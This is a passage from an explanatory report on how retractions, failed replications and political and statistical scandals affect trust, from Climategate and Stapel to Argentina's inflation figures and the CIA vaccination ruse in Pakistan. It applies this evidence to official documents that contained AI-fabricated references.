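An honest mistake therefore seems to hurt its authors' other papers but not other people's. If readers of official documents behave similarly, a careless reference list would reduce trust in the ministry's other reports but not in another ministry's reports on the same subject.

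Eminent scientists lost the most citations after retractions for misconduct. Among the most-cited quarter of authors, these retractions cut citations to earlier work by 17.4%, while retractions for mistakes cut them by 7.6%. Less eminent authors lost between 9% and 10% of these citations in both cases.

Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, seem to have found the opposite. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get most of the credit for joint work. Jin and colleagues studied who gets the blame by comparing 732 coauthors of 276 retracted papers. An author of average standing lost 10.8% of citations to earlier work, while eminent authors lost little or nothing. Less eminent authors lost the most citations when they had an eminent coauthor, and far fewer when their coauthors were newcomers with no earlier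 publications, perhaps because readers blamed the newcomers.

The two studies covered different kinds of scandal. Jin and colleagues excluded authors with several retractions, so they left out serial fraudsters, whose guilt is obvious. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger included them. They also offered a simple model that can explain both results. Suppose colleagues think a scientist is reliable with probability p, and unreliable scientists have papers retracted α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability that the scientist is reliable should fall to

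p / (p + (1 − p)α).

The table shows the result for a scientist with a strong reputation and one whom colleagues are unsure about. The starting probabilities are made up.

| How telling the retraction is | Strong reputation (95% before) | Uncertain reputation (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence (α = 2) | 90% | 33% |
| Strong evidence (α = 25) | 43% | 4% |

With weak evidence, the established scientist loses 5 points and the uncertain one loses 17. With strong evidence, the established scientist loses more, 52 points compared with 46. Similarly, a proven deception could ruin a statistics office whose reputation would easily survive a careless footnote.

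Scientists may still have overreacted to misconduct by eminent colleagues. Misconduct accounted for 38% of eminent authors' retractions and 42% of other authors'. If it were such strong evidence of unreliability, its share should be noticeably smaller among the most reliable scientists. The researchers suggested that publicity might explain the reaction, since far more people hear about a famous scientist's fraud.

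### Former collaborators and careers

*Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) examines how misconduct findings affect a culprit's innocent collaborators. It covers 36 cases of misconduct confirmed by the US Office of Research Integrity and 856 scientists who had published with the culprits in the previous five years but had no part in the tainted papers. Compared with 1,149 collaborators of similar grant holders, these scientists received 8% to 9% fewer citations per paper after the finding, even with all joint papers excluded. The least-cited quarter lost 34%, while the most-cited quarter had no significant loss.

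Hussinger and Pellens attributed the fall in citations to stigma and considered it largely wasteful, arguing that an old collaboration has no bearing on the quality of someone's other work. They did not test that claim, and collaborators can share training and bad habits. Their main measure is also weaker than the others in this section because it counts citations to the papers a scientist published in each year, including the years after the scandal. A change in what these scientists worked on could therefore explain part of the fall, although they published about as many papers as before.

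Retractions can end careers too. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) matched 2,743 researchers who had a retracted paper with similar researchers who had none. Those with retractions stopped publishing earlier, and the gap was larger when a retraction drew more attention online. Early-career researchers were much more likely to stop publishing. About three quarters of retracted papers drew no online attention in the months around the retraction. The official documents exposed since 2025 were in the news, so well-publicised retractions are probably the better comparison for them.

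Close colleagues seem to have been more forgiving than strangers, perhaps because they knew the researcher's work and had less need to judge it by a scandal. Among authors who continued publishing, those with a retraction kept and gained more collaborators than matched authors without one, though these collaborators tended to be less senior and less productive. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, studied 24,209 authors with retracted papers and found that their networks changed little compared with those of coauthors who had no retractions. Mongeon and Larivière (2014), in *Costly Collaborations*, also found no change in how much coauthors collaborated. But authors who gave up publishing have no later collaborations to count, so these results may miss the people who suffered most.

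### Was the suspicion justified?

Spillover is reasonable if papers connected to a retracted one are more likely to be bad. Mohasel Arjomandi tested this on 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. He recorded which of them cited work retracted by January 2024, then checked which were themselves retracted over the next 33 months. Journals retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted work and 0.035% of those that cited none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of being retracted later.

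Scientists have some reason to be wary of papers that cite retracted work, but 99.7% of papers with one retracted reference were not retracted themselves. Journals miss many bad papers, so the share that are unsound is certainly higher than 0.3%. Avoiding papers that cite retracted work would also give little protection, since 84% of the later retractions were of papers that cited none.

A journal's past retraction rate sometimes predicted a paper's retraction much better than the number of retracted works the paper cited. In late 2023 journals were retracting papers in bulk, many of them from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the test from September of that year and ranked papers both ways. Journals went on to retract 6.8% of the top 1,000 papers ranked by journal, but only 1.1% of the top 1,000 ranked by citations to retracted work. By January 2024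 the bulk retractions were over, and only one of the top 1,000 papers ranked by journal was later retracted. A department's record may be a similar guide to its other documents, giving strong reason for doubt while a review is under way and much weaker reason once the review has removed the bad documents.

### Errors that authors report themselves

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) compared retractions that authors requested after finding their own error with other retractions. They examined 667 retracted papers and 45,039 earlier papers by the same authors. When the authors had not reported the error, citations to each earlier paper fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported it, citations to their earlier papers did not fall significantly.

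In the long run, scientists cut citations to the retracted papers by 86% when the authors had reported the problem themselves and by 82% when they had not, so they were not overlooking the self-reported retractions. But they cited the authors' other work less only when somebody else had raised the problem.

Each earlier paper lost few citations, but the average author had about 26 such papers, and together they lost 2.36 citations a year. That is not far below the 2.88 lost by the average retracted paper. Similarly, slight doubt about every report from a ministry could do almost as much damage as the discrediting of one report.

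Some of the apparent benefit of self-reporting may come from the kind of error being reported. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that self-reported errors may be more innocent or easier to explain, and an author who has faked data is unlikely to report it. Authors were not randomly assigned to report their errors, so the study doesn't establish that governments would protect their other documents by admitting theirs.

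The University of Hawaii's economists could claim this benefit, but very few other official bodies could. Admitting a fault after a newspaper asks about it is not self-reporting as Lu and colleagues use the term.

### Which estimate fits an official document

Publishing unchecked AI output falls somewhere between honest error and fraud. The official didn't mean to deceive, but presented sources that nobody had read as if somebody had. Readers will disagree about how bad this is, and which estimate applies depends on their view. In the table, other authors' papers on the same subject represent documents from other institutions, and earlier papers by authors who had a paper retracted represent documents from the same institution.

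| How readers see the fabricated references | Closest kind of retraction | Citations to other authors' papers | Citations to the authors' own earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that leaves the findings sound | Plagiarism or duplicate publication | No fall | No estimate |
| An honest mistake | Honest mistake | No fall | 8.2% fall |
| A mistake the issuer reported itself | Self-reported error | No estimate | No significant fall |
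| Negligence | Uncertain intent | About 8% fall, possibly chance | No estimate |
| Deception | Fraud or misconduct | 7.8% fall | 17.6% fall |

The usual defence, that the findings still stand, would put a document in the first row. Readers might accept that defence for South Africa's immigration white paper, but are unlikely to accept it for the American grant notices. Falsely denying that anyone had used AI could lead readers to place a document closer to the last row, even if the original fault was carelessness.

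These percentages are not forecasts of public trust. Citations record what experts choose to use, and experts who avoid one paper can usually cite another. Experts also can't react to a retraction they don't know about. Mohasel Arjomandi cites earlier work showing that only 5.4% of later citations to retracted papers mentioned the retraction, which suggests that many scientists had missed it. An average fall of 6% could therefore hide a strong reaction among the few who knew. But scientists who feared for their reputations may have avoided papers they still trusted.

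These studies can detect extra doubt about a retracted paper's neighbours, but not a general loss of trust in science. They compare affected papers with other scientific papers, often from the same journals. If a scandal made scientists trust all research a little less, both groups would be affected equally and the researchers would find no effect. Scientists also have to cite something, so a general loss of trust might not reduce citations at all. To detect such a loss, researchers have to ask people directly how much they trust science.

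## How the public responds to failures in science

In experiments, people trust scientists less after reading about fraud or failed studies. In national surveys taken around real scandals, trust falls less or not at all. Both results can be right, because most people never hear about most scandals and remember little about those they do hear of.

### Failed replications

Psychologists have closely studied how the public responds to failures in science because their own field has had such failures. In 2015 the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported repeating 100 published studies and getting the original result in only about 40 of these replications.

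*Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) describes five online studies of how people react to this news. Wingen published the studies with Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich in 2020. The researchers first asked 271 people to guess how many of the 100 studies had replicated, and the average guess was 61. Only eleven people had heard of the project, and the one who claimed to know the result said it was 14.

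The researchers then told each of 269 other people that 39, 61 or 83 of the studies had replicated. Participants rated statements such as "I trust the psychological science community to do what is right" from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 4.63 among those told 39, 4.94 among those told 61 and 5.26 among those told 83. The gap between the lowest and highest groups was 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect. About 69% of those told 83 trusted psychologists more than the typical person told 39 did. In a repeat with 297 people, the gap was 0.48 standard deviations.

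Real news of the project probably reduces trust less than these figures suggest. People expected about 61 successes, not 83, so it is fairer to compare the group that read 61 with the group that read 39. Their trust differed by only 0.31 points, which could be chance.

Doubt about old findings also need not extend to new ones. Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens found in 2018 that people who learned about psychology's replication problems had less trust in its past research, according to Mede et al.'s study of German attitudes to the replication crisis. Wingen cites the same experiment as evidence that trust in future findings may survive. If people treat official documents in the same way, they could remain suspicious of a ministry's old reports but not of its new ones.

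### Whether news of reforms helps

Since the replication failures, many psychologists have begun publishing their data and registering their plans before a study starts. Wingen and his colleagues tested whether learning about these reforms or the causes of the failures would restore trust. All participants in the table below read that only 39 of the 100 studies had replicated, and the comparison groups read nothing more.

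| What else people read | Their trust (1 to 7) | Trust in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists have become more open | 4.80 | 4.66 |
| Small differences between people or procedures affect results | 4.80 | 4.76 |
| Researchers used bad practices to get striking results | 4.45 | 4.76 |
| Reforms followed, and 83 of 100 newer studies replicated | 4.54 | 4.35 |
| Reforms followed, but only 41 of 100 newer studies replicated | 4.32 | 4.35 |

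None of these differences is statistically significant. Even people who read the researchers' invented claim that the problem had been solved trusted psychologists only slightly more. But no group had more than 100 people, too few to detect a small benefit reliably. The texts were also only as long as a brief news item.

A longer explanation may work a little better. *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* reports a preregistered experiment with 390 people. Participants who received a comprehensive account of the crisis and the reforms trusted researchers slightly more than those who learned only about the crisis.

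Announcing reforms can also reduce trust. In Anvari and Lakens' experiment, people who read about proposed reforms had less trust in psychology afterward. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) relays one possible explanation, that readers were surprised to learn psychologists did not already work this way. A ministry that promises to check every reference takes the same risk, since many readers will have assumed that someone already did.

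### Researchers who doubt their own work

To study trust in a single researcher, Altenmüller and colleagues had 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist, Dr Romberg, about one of his old studies. In some versions he volunteered that the results were "probably not quite right" because the study had weaknesses. In others he had no doubts and saw no weaknesses. Readers thought the self-critical Romberg more honest and well-meaning, and no less competent. His self-criticism did not change how credible they expected his future research to be.

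His plans mattered far more. Readers rated the credibility of his future work at about 4.2 on a six-point scale when they learned that he would adopt at least some of the current reforms, and at about 2.9 when they learned that he would adopt none. It made little difference whether he promised a few reforms or many.

These comparisons can't show whether admitting doubts gains trust or denying them loses it, so the researchers ran a second study with a neutral version, in which the psychologist described his old findings without saying how sure he was of them. The table gives average ratings from the 288 people in this part of the study, again on six-point scales.

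| What readers rated | He had no doubts | He did not comment | He had doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Admitting doubts was no better than staying silent, as the small differences between the last two columns could be chance. Insisting that the findings were definite clearly did harm. Most of the bodies that issued faulty documents in 2025 and 2026 began by insisting that the substance was sound, a response closest to the one in the first column.

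The comparison with officials has limits. The fictional psychologist raised his doubts without being accused of anything and had made no careless mistake. His remark also suggested that he had since become a better researcher. Altenmüller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that is closer to the case of a bad footnote, in which a science blogger admitted to overstating a result. Readers thought the blogger more honest for admitting it, but less expert. An official who admits to pasting in unread references might get the same mixed response. Participants were also unusually well educated, with 90% of those in the second study either studying at a university or holding a degree.

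### One fraud or a whole field in crisis

Journalists can present a failure as one person's misconduct or as a sign that a whole system is broken. Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson compared these two approaches in an experiment with 4,497 American adults in early 2019, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. One group read about a discovery, such as a new treatment for leukaemia. Other groups read about a scientist whose work on eating behaviour had been retracted, about an "alarming increase" in retractions presented as evidence that science is in crisis, or about psychologists trying to make their research more reliable. A control group read about baseball.

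In Ophir and Jamieson's study, *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science*, stories about problems in science lowered trust in scientists and worsened people's opinions of them. According to the abstract, the "crisis" stories had more extensive effects than stories about a dishonest scientist or about psychologists tackling the problem. Ophir and Jamieson called the effects "adverse, if small", and support for funding science did not change.

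For official documents, this suggests that a feature describing AI fabrications as widespread in government could damage trust more than a report on one ministry's bad references, because readers of the report can blame that ministry.

Readers' responses to the stories also depended on how much they already trusted science. Those who thought the problem stories typical were more likely to believe that science corrects itself if they already trusted science, and less likely to believe it if they had little trust in science. Governments may have more readers who start with little trust. *Greater trust in science, but not among everyone* (Erasmus Magazine, 2025) reports a 2025 Dutch survey in which people rated their trust in science at an average of 7.53 out of 10 and their trust in the government at only 4.33.

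The experiments fit the idea that a failure reduces trust most in the scientist at fault, less in that scientist's field, and least in scientists in general. The psychologist who denied any doubts was rated about 0.66 standard deviations less credible than the one who made no comment. Trust in psychologists as a group differed by just under 0.5 between people who read the worst and best replication figures, and trust in scientists in general fell slightly in Ophir and Jamieson's experiment. Mede et al. also cite an experiment in which a failed replication made people trust the original study's authors less.

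This is weak support, though, because each experiment described a different kind of failure. A proper test would have the same people read about one failure and then rate the researcher, the field and science as a whole.

### Climategate

In November 2009 somebody broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails between climate scientists. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating their results, and the affair became known as Climategate. Several investigations found no support for the accusation. Climategate is therefore evidence of how the public responds to an apparent failure, whether or not scientists did anything wrong.

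*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared a national survey of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 around New Year 2010. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell 9 points to 74%. Scientists remained well ahead of every other source in the survey, including weather reporters at 56% and the mainstream media at 36%.

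It is hard to say how much of the fall Climategate caused. Only 29% of Americans had heard of it, and about a quarter had followed it at all. Of those who had followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, which amounts to about 13% of all adults. Climategate could explain the whole 9-point fall only if most of these people had gone from trusting scientists to distrusting them. Many probably had little trust to lose, since 80% of conservatives who followed the story said they now trusted scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals. People asked whether a scandal has changed their minds may also answer with an opinion they already held.

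Other events between the two surveys could have contributed. Unemployment rose from 6.6% to about 10%, climate change received much less news coverage, and the second survey followed an unusually cold December. Other polls had already found Americans becoming more sceptical of global warming months before the emails appeared. The best evidence for a sudden effect comes from a note by Leiserowitz and colleagues about two polling organisations that asked an identical question two weeks apart in 2009. Trust in what scientists say about the environment was 11% lower in the later poll. The economy can't have changed much in two weeks, but polls by different organisations often differ somewhat anyway.

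Over a longer period, trust seems to have remained steady. *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that the share of Americans who at least moderately trusted scientists' statements on the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. The Stanford researchers conclude that trust never wavered after 2009. However, those two figures don't rule out a temporary fall, and Leiserowitz and colleagues' measure had recovered only to 76% by May 2011.

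The Stanford group also asked about a case much closer to the AI fabrications. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had given a wrong date, 2035, for the melting of the Himalayan glaciers in an official report that governments around the world relied on. Journalists reported the error widely. By June 2010 a quarter of Americans remembered hearing about mistakes in the report, but 81% of those could recall no details, so only about 5% of Americans remembered anything specific. Yet 13% said that the IPCC's reports should not be trusted, so at least some of them must have had other reasons.

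### Diederik Stapel

In 2011 the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel was exposed for inventing the data in dozens of papers. In 2012 the education ministry told its incoming minister that trust in science was declining, citing disputes over vaccination and the climate. Tiemeijer and de Jonge (2013), in *Hoeveel vertrouwen hebben Nederlanders in wetenschap?* ("How much trust do the Dutch have in science?"), looked for figures to support such claims and found almost none.

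The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from surveys in 2010 and 2013, in which a government research institute asked people how much they trusted various sources of information on climate change and vaccination. Trust in scientific institutions was slightly higher in 2013, after the fraud. The fraud may still have reduced trust in science, because a general rise in trust could have hidden the loss. Tiemeijer and de Jonge show that Dutch trust in institutions as different as parliament and the newspapers often rises and falls together, probably with the public mood.

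Many people may also not have connected Stapel with "science". In a 2009 survey on what the word brought to mind, 21% of Dutch respondents mentioned subjects such as physics, chemistry and mathematics, and only 7% mentioned the social sciences. Someone could therefore have lost trust in social psychology without changing the score they gave science.

Regular Dutch surveys began only in 2012, after the exposure, so they can't show its immediate effect, but they show no lasting decline since then. Rathenau Instituut's *Trust in Science in the Netherlands* (2018) reports that trust was undiminished, although people had less trust in scientists who worked for governments or businesses. The average score then rose slightly, from 7.42 in 2021 to 7.53 in 2025. But Erasmus Magazine also reports a sharp increase in the share of people who score science at 5 or below, so the average can stay stable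 while the group with very little trust grows.

### Why a real loss of trust may not show up in surveys

Everyone in an experiment reads the bad news and answers questions about it minutes later, whereas most respondents in a national survey have never heard it. If only people who heard the news change their minds, the change in the national average is the share of people who heard it multiplied by the average change among them.

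In Wingen's repeat experiment, trust was 0.61 points lower among people who read the worst figures than among those who read the best. Suppose a scandal lowers trust by the same amount among people who notice it. If 4% of the public notice, the的share of Wingen's first participants who had heard of the Reproducibility Project, average trust falls by only 0.02 points. Two surveys of 1,000 people each could not reliably detect that change. If answers varied as much as Wingen's, the average would have to fall by about 0.11 points to be statistically significant, which would require nearly a fifth of the public to notice the scandal. If only 4% noticed, each survey would need about 22,000 people to detect the fall reliably.

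The effect may also have faded before a survey measures it. None of the surveys above tracked trust week by week after a scandal, but *Does a Scientific Breakthrough Increase Confidence in Science?* describes repeated American surveys after good news, the first human trial of a Zika vaccine in August 2016. People paid more attention to Zika for at least six weeks, but their increased trust in science lasted only two. Interest in scandals can also be brief. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* describes research showing that Climategate and the glacier error had no long-term effect on public interest in climate change or in the idea that it was a hoax. A survey held every three years would miss most of these brief changes.

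A negligible fall in average trust nationwide can still matter if the few people who heard about the fabrication are the ones who use the documents. Teachers in Newfoundland and Labrador, for example, are much more likely than most Canadians to have heard about the invented sources in the province's Education Accord, which they have to carry out. A survey of those teachers could detect a loss of trust that a national poll would almost certainly miss.

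## Government scandals and false official information

National surveys can also miss changes in trust that cancel out. A scandal may lower trust in politicians in general but make a particular politician look better by comparison. Psychologists call the first effect assimilation, because people judge others to be like the bad example, and call the second contrast. With official documents, assimilation would mean doubting a sound report because another one cited invented sources, while contrast would mean trusting the sound report more because it looks careful by comparison.

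### Judging other politicians by a disgraced one

Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, found both effects among 32 students at the University of Mannheim. They asked half the students to name politicians involved in the Barschel scandal, a West German affair of the late 1980s in which Christian Democrats were accused of dirty tricks against Social Democrats. They asked the other half only at the end. All the students rated, from 1 to 11, the trustworthiness of German politicians in general and of three well-known politicians who had no part in the affair. Half rated politicians in general first, and the rest started with the three individuals.

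| What students rated | Scandal question came last | Scandal question came first |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians in general, rated first | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Three named politicians, rated first | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Politicians in general, rated second | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Three named politicians, rated second | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Bless and Schwarz explained the first two rows by how people form a judgment. Someone asked about "politicians" thinks of a few, and if Uwe Barschel is among them, the whole group looks worse. But someone asked about Norbert Blüm, one of the three named politicians, is judging a different person, so Barschel becomes a standard of comparison and Blüm looks honest beside him.

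The last two rows show how much question order matters. Students seem to have based their second rating on their first. Those who thought about the scandal and then rated the three individuals favourably also rated politicians in general favourably. A pollster could conclude that the same scandal had raised or lowered trust in politicians, depending on which question came first. A survey about AI fabrications that began by asking about a respected statistics office could mislead in the same way.

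This is weak evidence by present standards. Each number in the table is the average of eight students' ratings. With groups that small, only differences of about one standard deviation or more are statistically significant, so any significant result will look large and may be badly exaggerated. A researcher would now recruit about 64 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The fall in trust in politicians in general was barely significant, and the rise for the named politicians was not significant. The best-supported result is that the two ratings moved in opposite directions. All the students had said they preferred no party, which makes them unusual judges of politicians.

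The same researchers later repeated the result with two colleagues in *Reducing context effects by adding context information* (Bless, Igou and colleagues). Thinking of an untrustworthy politician again lowered trust in politicians in general and raised trust in specific ones. Both effects were weaker when people also had other relevant politicians in mind. Readers who can recall several sound government reports may likewise react less to one bad one.

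In *When political expertise moderates the impact of scandals on young adults' judgments*, Régner and Le Floch (2005) examined whether a scandal's effects depend on how much people know about it. In *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020) questioned the same voters before and just after a major scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among the candidate's supporters who knew most about the scandal, trust in other politicians fell. This spillover occurred even without a worse opinion of the candidate, so loyal supporters may excuse their own side and still think less of politics.

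Bless and Schwarz expected contrast only for people the public already knows. People have to judge an unknown politician by their opinion of politicians in general, which the scandal has just lowered. Their experiment didn't test this, but it matters for official documents because most readers know nothing about the next report from a ministry. They would probably judge it by its category, while a well-known statistics office might benefit from another body's scandal. The effect on trust would also depend heavily on whether readers thought of the bad document as a government report, a consultant's report or something written by AI.

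### Scandals in Spain and China

A real scandal in Spain broke during a survey, which allowed a much larger test. Interviewers for the European Social Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions, started work there on 23 January 2013. On 31 January the newspaper El País published internal accounts written by Luis Bárcenas, the treasurer of the governing People's Party. The accounts indicated that the party had taken illegal donations and paid cash bonuses to its senior members.

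The 230 people who answered the survey before that day gave politicians an average of 2.3 out of 10 for trust. The 1,198 who answered between then and the end of February gave them 1.8. Adjusting for differences in age, education, work, past vote and region barely changed the gap. The survey was also under way in Denmark, where trust in politicians did not fall, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the gap. The newspaper El Mundo had already written about Bárcenas on 18 January, so some people in the earlier group may have lost trust before their interview, which would mean the true effect was larger.

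The loss seems to have faded. It was about 0.5 points among people who answered in the first week, but 0.32 points and no longer statistically significant among everyone who answered up to 12 May. The second figure includes the early answers, so trust had probably recovered further among people who answered in the spring. Supporters of the governing party lost about as much trust as everyone else.

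El País alone published 174 articles about Bárcenas in the first six days, so few Spaniards can have missed the story. That helps explain why a national survey could detect its effect.

Trust can take longer to recover when a scandal has practical consequences. In *Trust no more?*, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro (2018) used a 2009 survey to study corruption scandals in Spanish local government between 1999 and 2009. People's perceptions of corruption gradually returned to their earlier level, but trust in local politicians stayed low for longer. The researchers attributed this to the side effects of corruption, such as strained budgets and fragmented local governments. An AI-fabricated source that changed nothing may therefore be forgotten sooner than one that contributed to someone losing a grant.

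The Chinese government seems to have lost trust by exposing its own officials' wrongdoing. After Xi Jinping took power in 2012, the Communist Party began a campaign against corrupt officials, investigating 350,000 of them by October 2017 and publicising their bribes, mansions and mistresses. *How corruption investigations undermine regime support* (Wang and Dickson, 2021) compared a survey of 3,874 people in 2010 with one of 4,128 people in the same cities in 2014 to test whether support for the party had changed differently in provinces with more investigations. Every 200 investigations, roughly the average for a province, lowered support for the central party by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

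Investigations reduced support only among people who had thought officials were honest. Those who already thought officials were corrupt presumably learned nothing new. Fang, Lai and Xia (2024), in *Anti-Corruption and Political Trust*, followed the same individuals over time and similarly found that the anti-corruption campaign reduced trust on average, particularly among groups who had known less about corruption beforehand.

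These results fit the earlier calculations, in which news changes readers' beliefs only to the extent that it is unexpected. A reader who already assumed that nobody checks the footnotes may not change her mind when somebody finds an invented source.

Wang and Dickson's design can't show whether the campaign as a whole reduced support for the party, because it reached every province and they could only compare provinces with more investigations to those with fewer. Opinions may also improve later. Pan, Shu and Ye, in *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns*, describe growing evidence that investigations make a government look worse in the short run but eventually convince people that corruption has declined.

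The Chinese result seems to conflict with the finding that scientists who report their own errors keep their colleagues' trust. But those scientists usually admitted a single mistake, whereas the Communist Party revealed far more corruption than many people had imagined. South Africa's home affairs department could be in the party's position if its lawyers' review uncovers dozens of bad reference lists.

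### Argentina's inflation figures

Corruption scandals are only indirect evidence about trust in documents, because an official can take bribes and still publish accurate figures. Argentina is a closer precedent because its government published false information for almost nine years and much of the public knew it.

In early 2007, with inflation above 10% for a second year, Argentina's government dismissed senior staff at INDEC, the national statistics institute, including Graciela Bevacqua, who led the team that calculated the consumer price index. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC's employees told the public what had happened. From then on, the official annual rate was about 10 percentage points below independent estimates. In December 2015 a new government suspended the index.

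Argentines had several other sources of inflation data. A company called PriceStats calculated inflation from the prices on retailers' websites, Bevacqua published her own index, and some provinces continued to collect honest data. When the government began fining economists for publishing estimates, opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published the average of those estimates.

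*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) first compared these figures with a monthly survey of households' inflation expectations for the next year. Once the manipulation began, expectations quickly moved away from the official rate and followed the unofficial ones. So households did not simply believe the government, but this comparison can't show whether they ignored the official figures or used them after correcting for the bias.

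The researchers ran an experiment with 3,138 adults in an online opinion poll in December 2012. A comparison group of 750 received no information. Everyone else read a sentence that put annual inflation at about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official indicator from INDEC or an unofficial one from private analysts. Participants then estimated inflation over the past year. The table shows their average estimates.

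| Rate in the sentence | Official source | Unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |
| No information | 28.3% | 28.3% |

The numbers in the official column vary, so people did not ignore official figures, but they did not take them at face value either. An official 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30%. On average, people correctly treated the official rate as about 10 points too low.

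Cavallo and colleagues described this behaviour with a simple model. Let b be the amount by which a person thinks the official figure differs from the truth, here −10 points. Her new estimate of inflation is then

(1 − w₁ − w₂) × her old estimate + w₁ × the unofficial figure + w₂ × (the official figure − b).

The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how precise she thinks each source is. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 25%, sees an unofficial figure of 25% and an official one of 10%, and gives each figure a weight of a quarter. Her estimate would fall to 21.25% if she believed the official figure and stay at 25% if she ignored it. Correcting for the bias turns the official 10% into 20%, so her estimate falls to 23.75%, which means she still learns something from a source she knows is false.

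Two economists raised objections in comments published with the paper. Ricardo Reis pointed out that people tend to repeat any number they have just seen, even a useless one. The researchers' earlier work suggested that only about half of the reaction in such experiments is genuine. The tendency to repeat numbers could explain why estimates rise down each column, but not why the same number had different effects depending on its source. Reis also doubted that the data could establish that people applied a fixed correction of 10 points, since they might have multiplied the official figure or considered it less precise.

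Stefan Nagel objected that participants didn't know which indicator they were reading about. To avoid inventing figures, the researchers had used real official statistics of different kinds, and the official 30% was actually wage growth. Some participants may have guessed that it was not the usual price index. The sample was also unusual, since about 61% had finished college or similar training, compared with 16% of Argentines, and only 24% had voted for the president, who won 54% of the vote. Less educated people might correct the figures less accurately, and the government's supporters might not correct them at all.

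The manipulation may even have damaged trust in genuine figures. Participants responded about twice as strongly to a rise in the stated inflation rate from 20% to 30% as to a rise from 10% to 20%, even when the source was unofficial. Cavallo and colleagues suggested that years of false low figures had taught people to suspect any low figure, whoever published it. If so, distrust of the government's statistics had spread to independent ones. However, the researchers had no comparable experiment from before 2007, and Reis offered another explanation, that people worry more about underestimating inflation than overestimating it.

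Even people who can correct a false statistic are worse off than people who have a true one. In the experiment, unofficial figures raised participants' confidence in their own estimates almost twice as much as official figures did, although this difference could be due to chance. Nagel cited research showing that the prices of similar goods varied 13% more after the manipulation began, perhaps because businesses had become less certain of the general price level. Investors also demanded compensation, and the yield on Argentina's inflation-linked bonds, whose payments depended on the false index, rose from about 5% in 2007 to nearly 15% in 2008.

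### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In Pakistan, the exposure of a covert US operation brought undeserved suspicion on the government's health workers and vaccines. In early 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. To get DNA from the children there, it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as a cover. The vaccines were apparently genuine, and the health workers Afridi hired did not know the real purpose. The Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

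The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that polio vaccination was a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. They now had a true story to support their accusations and told parents that vaccinators could be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) measured what happened to routine vaccination. It used a government household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer had seen it recorded on the child's card. Most Pakistani children who get the polio vaccine receive their first dose within three months of birth, so parents of children born after July 2011 made this decision knowing about the scheme, while most parents of children born before April 2011 had already made it.

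The researchers compared these two groups of children in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties, measured by votes in the 2008 election. Parents in districts with more Islamist voters were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and believe them. The comparison assumes that vaccination rates would otherwise have changed similarly in all districts, and the researchers found no sign of different trends before the revelation.

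Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% of children to 35% would count as 30%. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age barely changed. The coalition of Islamist parties had won only 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts, so the declines were concentrated in a few parts of the country.

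The refusals extended beyond the vaccine that the CIA had used. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann studied vaccines against polio, measles and a group of diseases that includes tetanus. In the same districts, parents of sick children also became less likely to consult qualified doctors and more likely to go to informal healers. Polio cases increased too. A district where Islamist support was one standard deviation higher had about 0.8 more cases, roughly equal to the average number per district.

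The fall does not seem to be due to the health service offering fewer vaccinations. Administrative records showed no difference in the number of vaccination drives between districts with high and low Islamist support. The Taliban murdered dozens of vaccinators, but the attacks began in July 2012, after nearly all the children in the study had been born. The study also left out the tribal areas, where the Taliban banned vaccination drives and many of the attacks took place.

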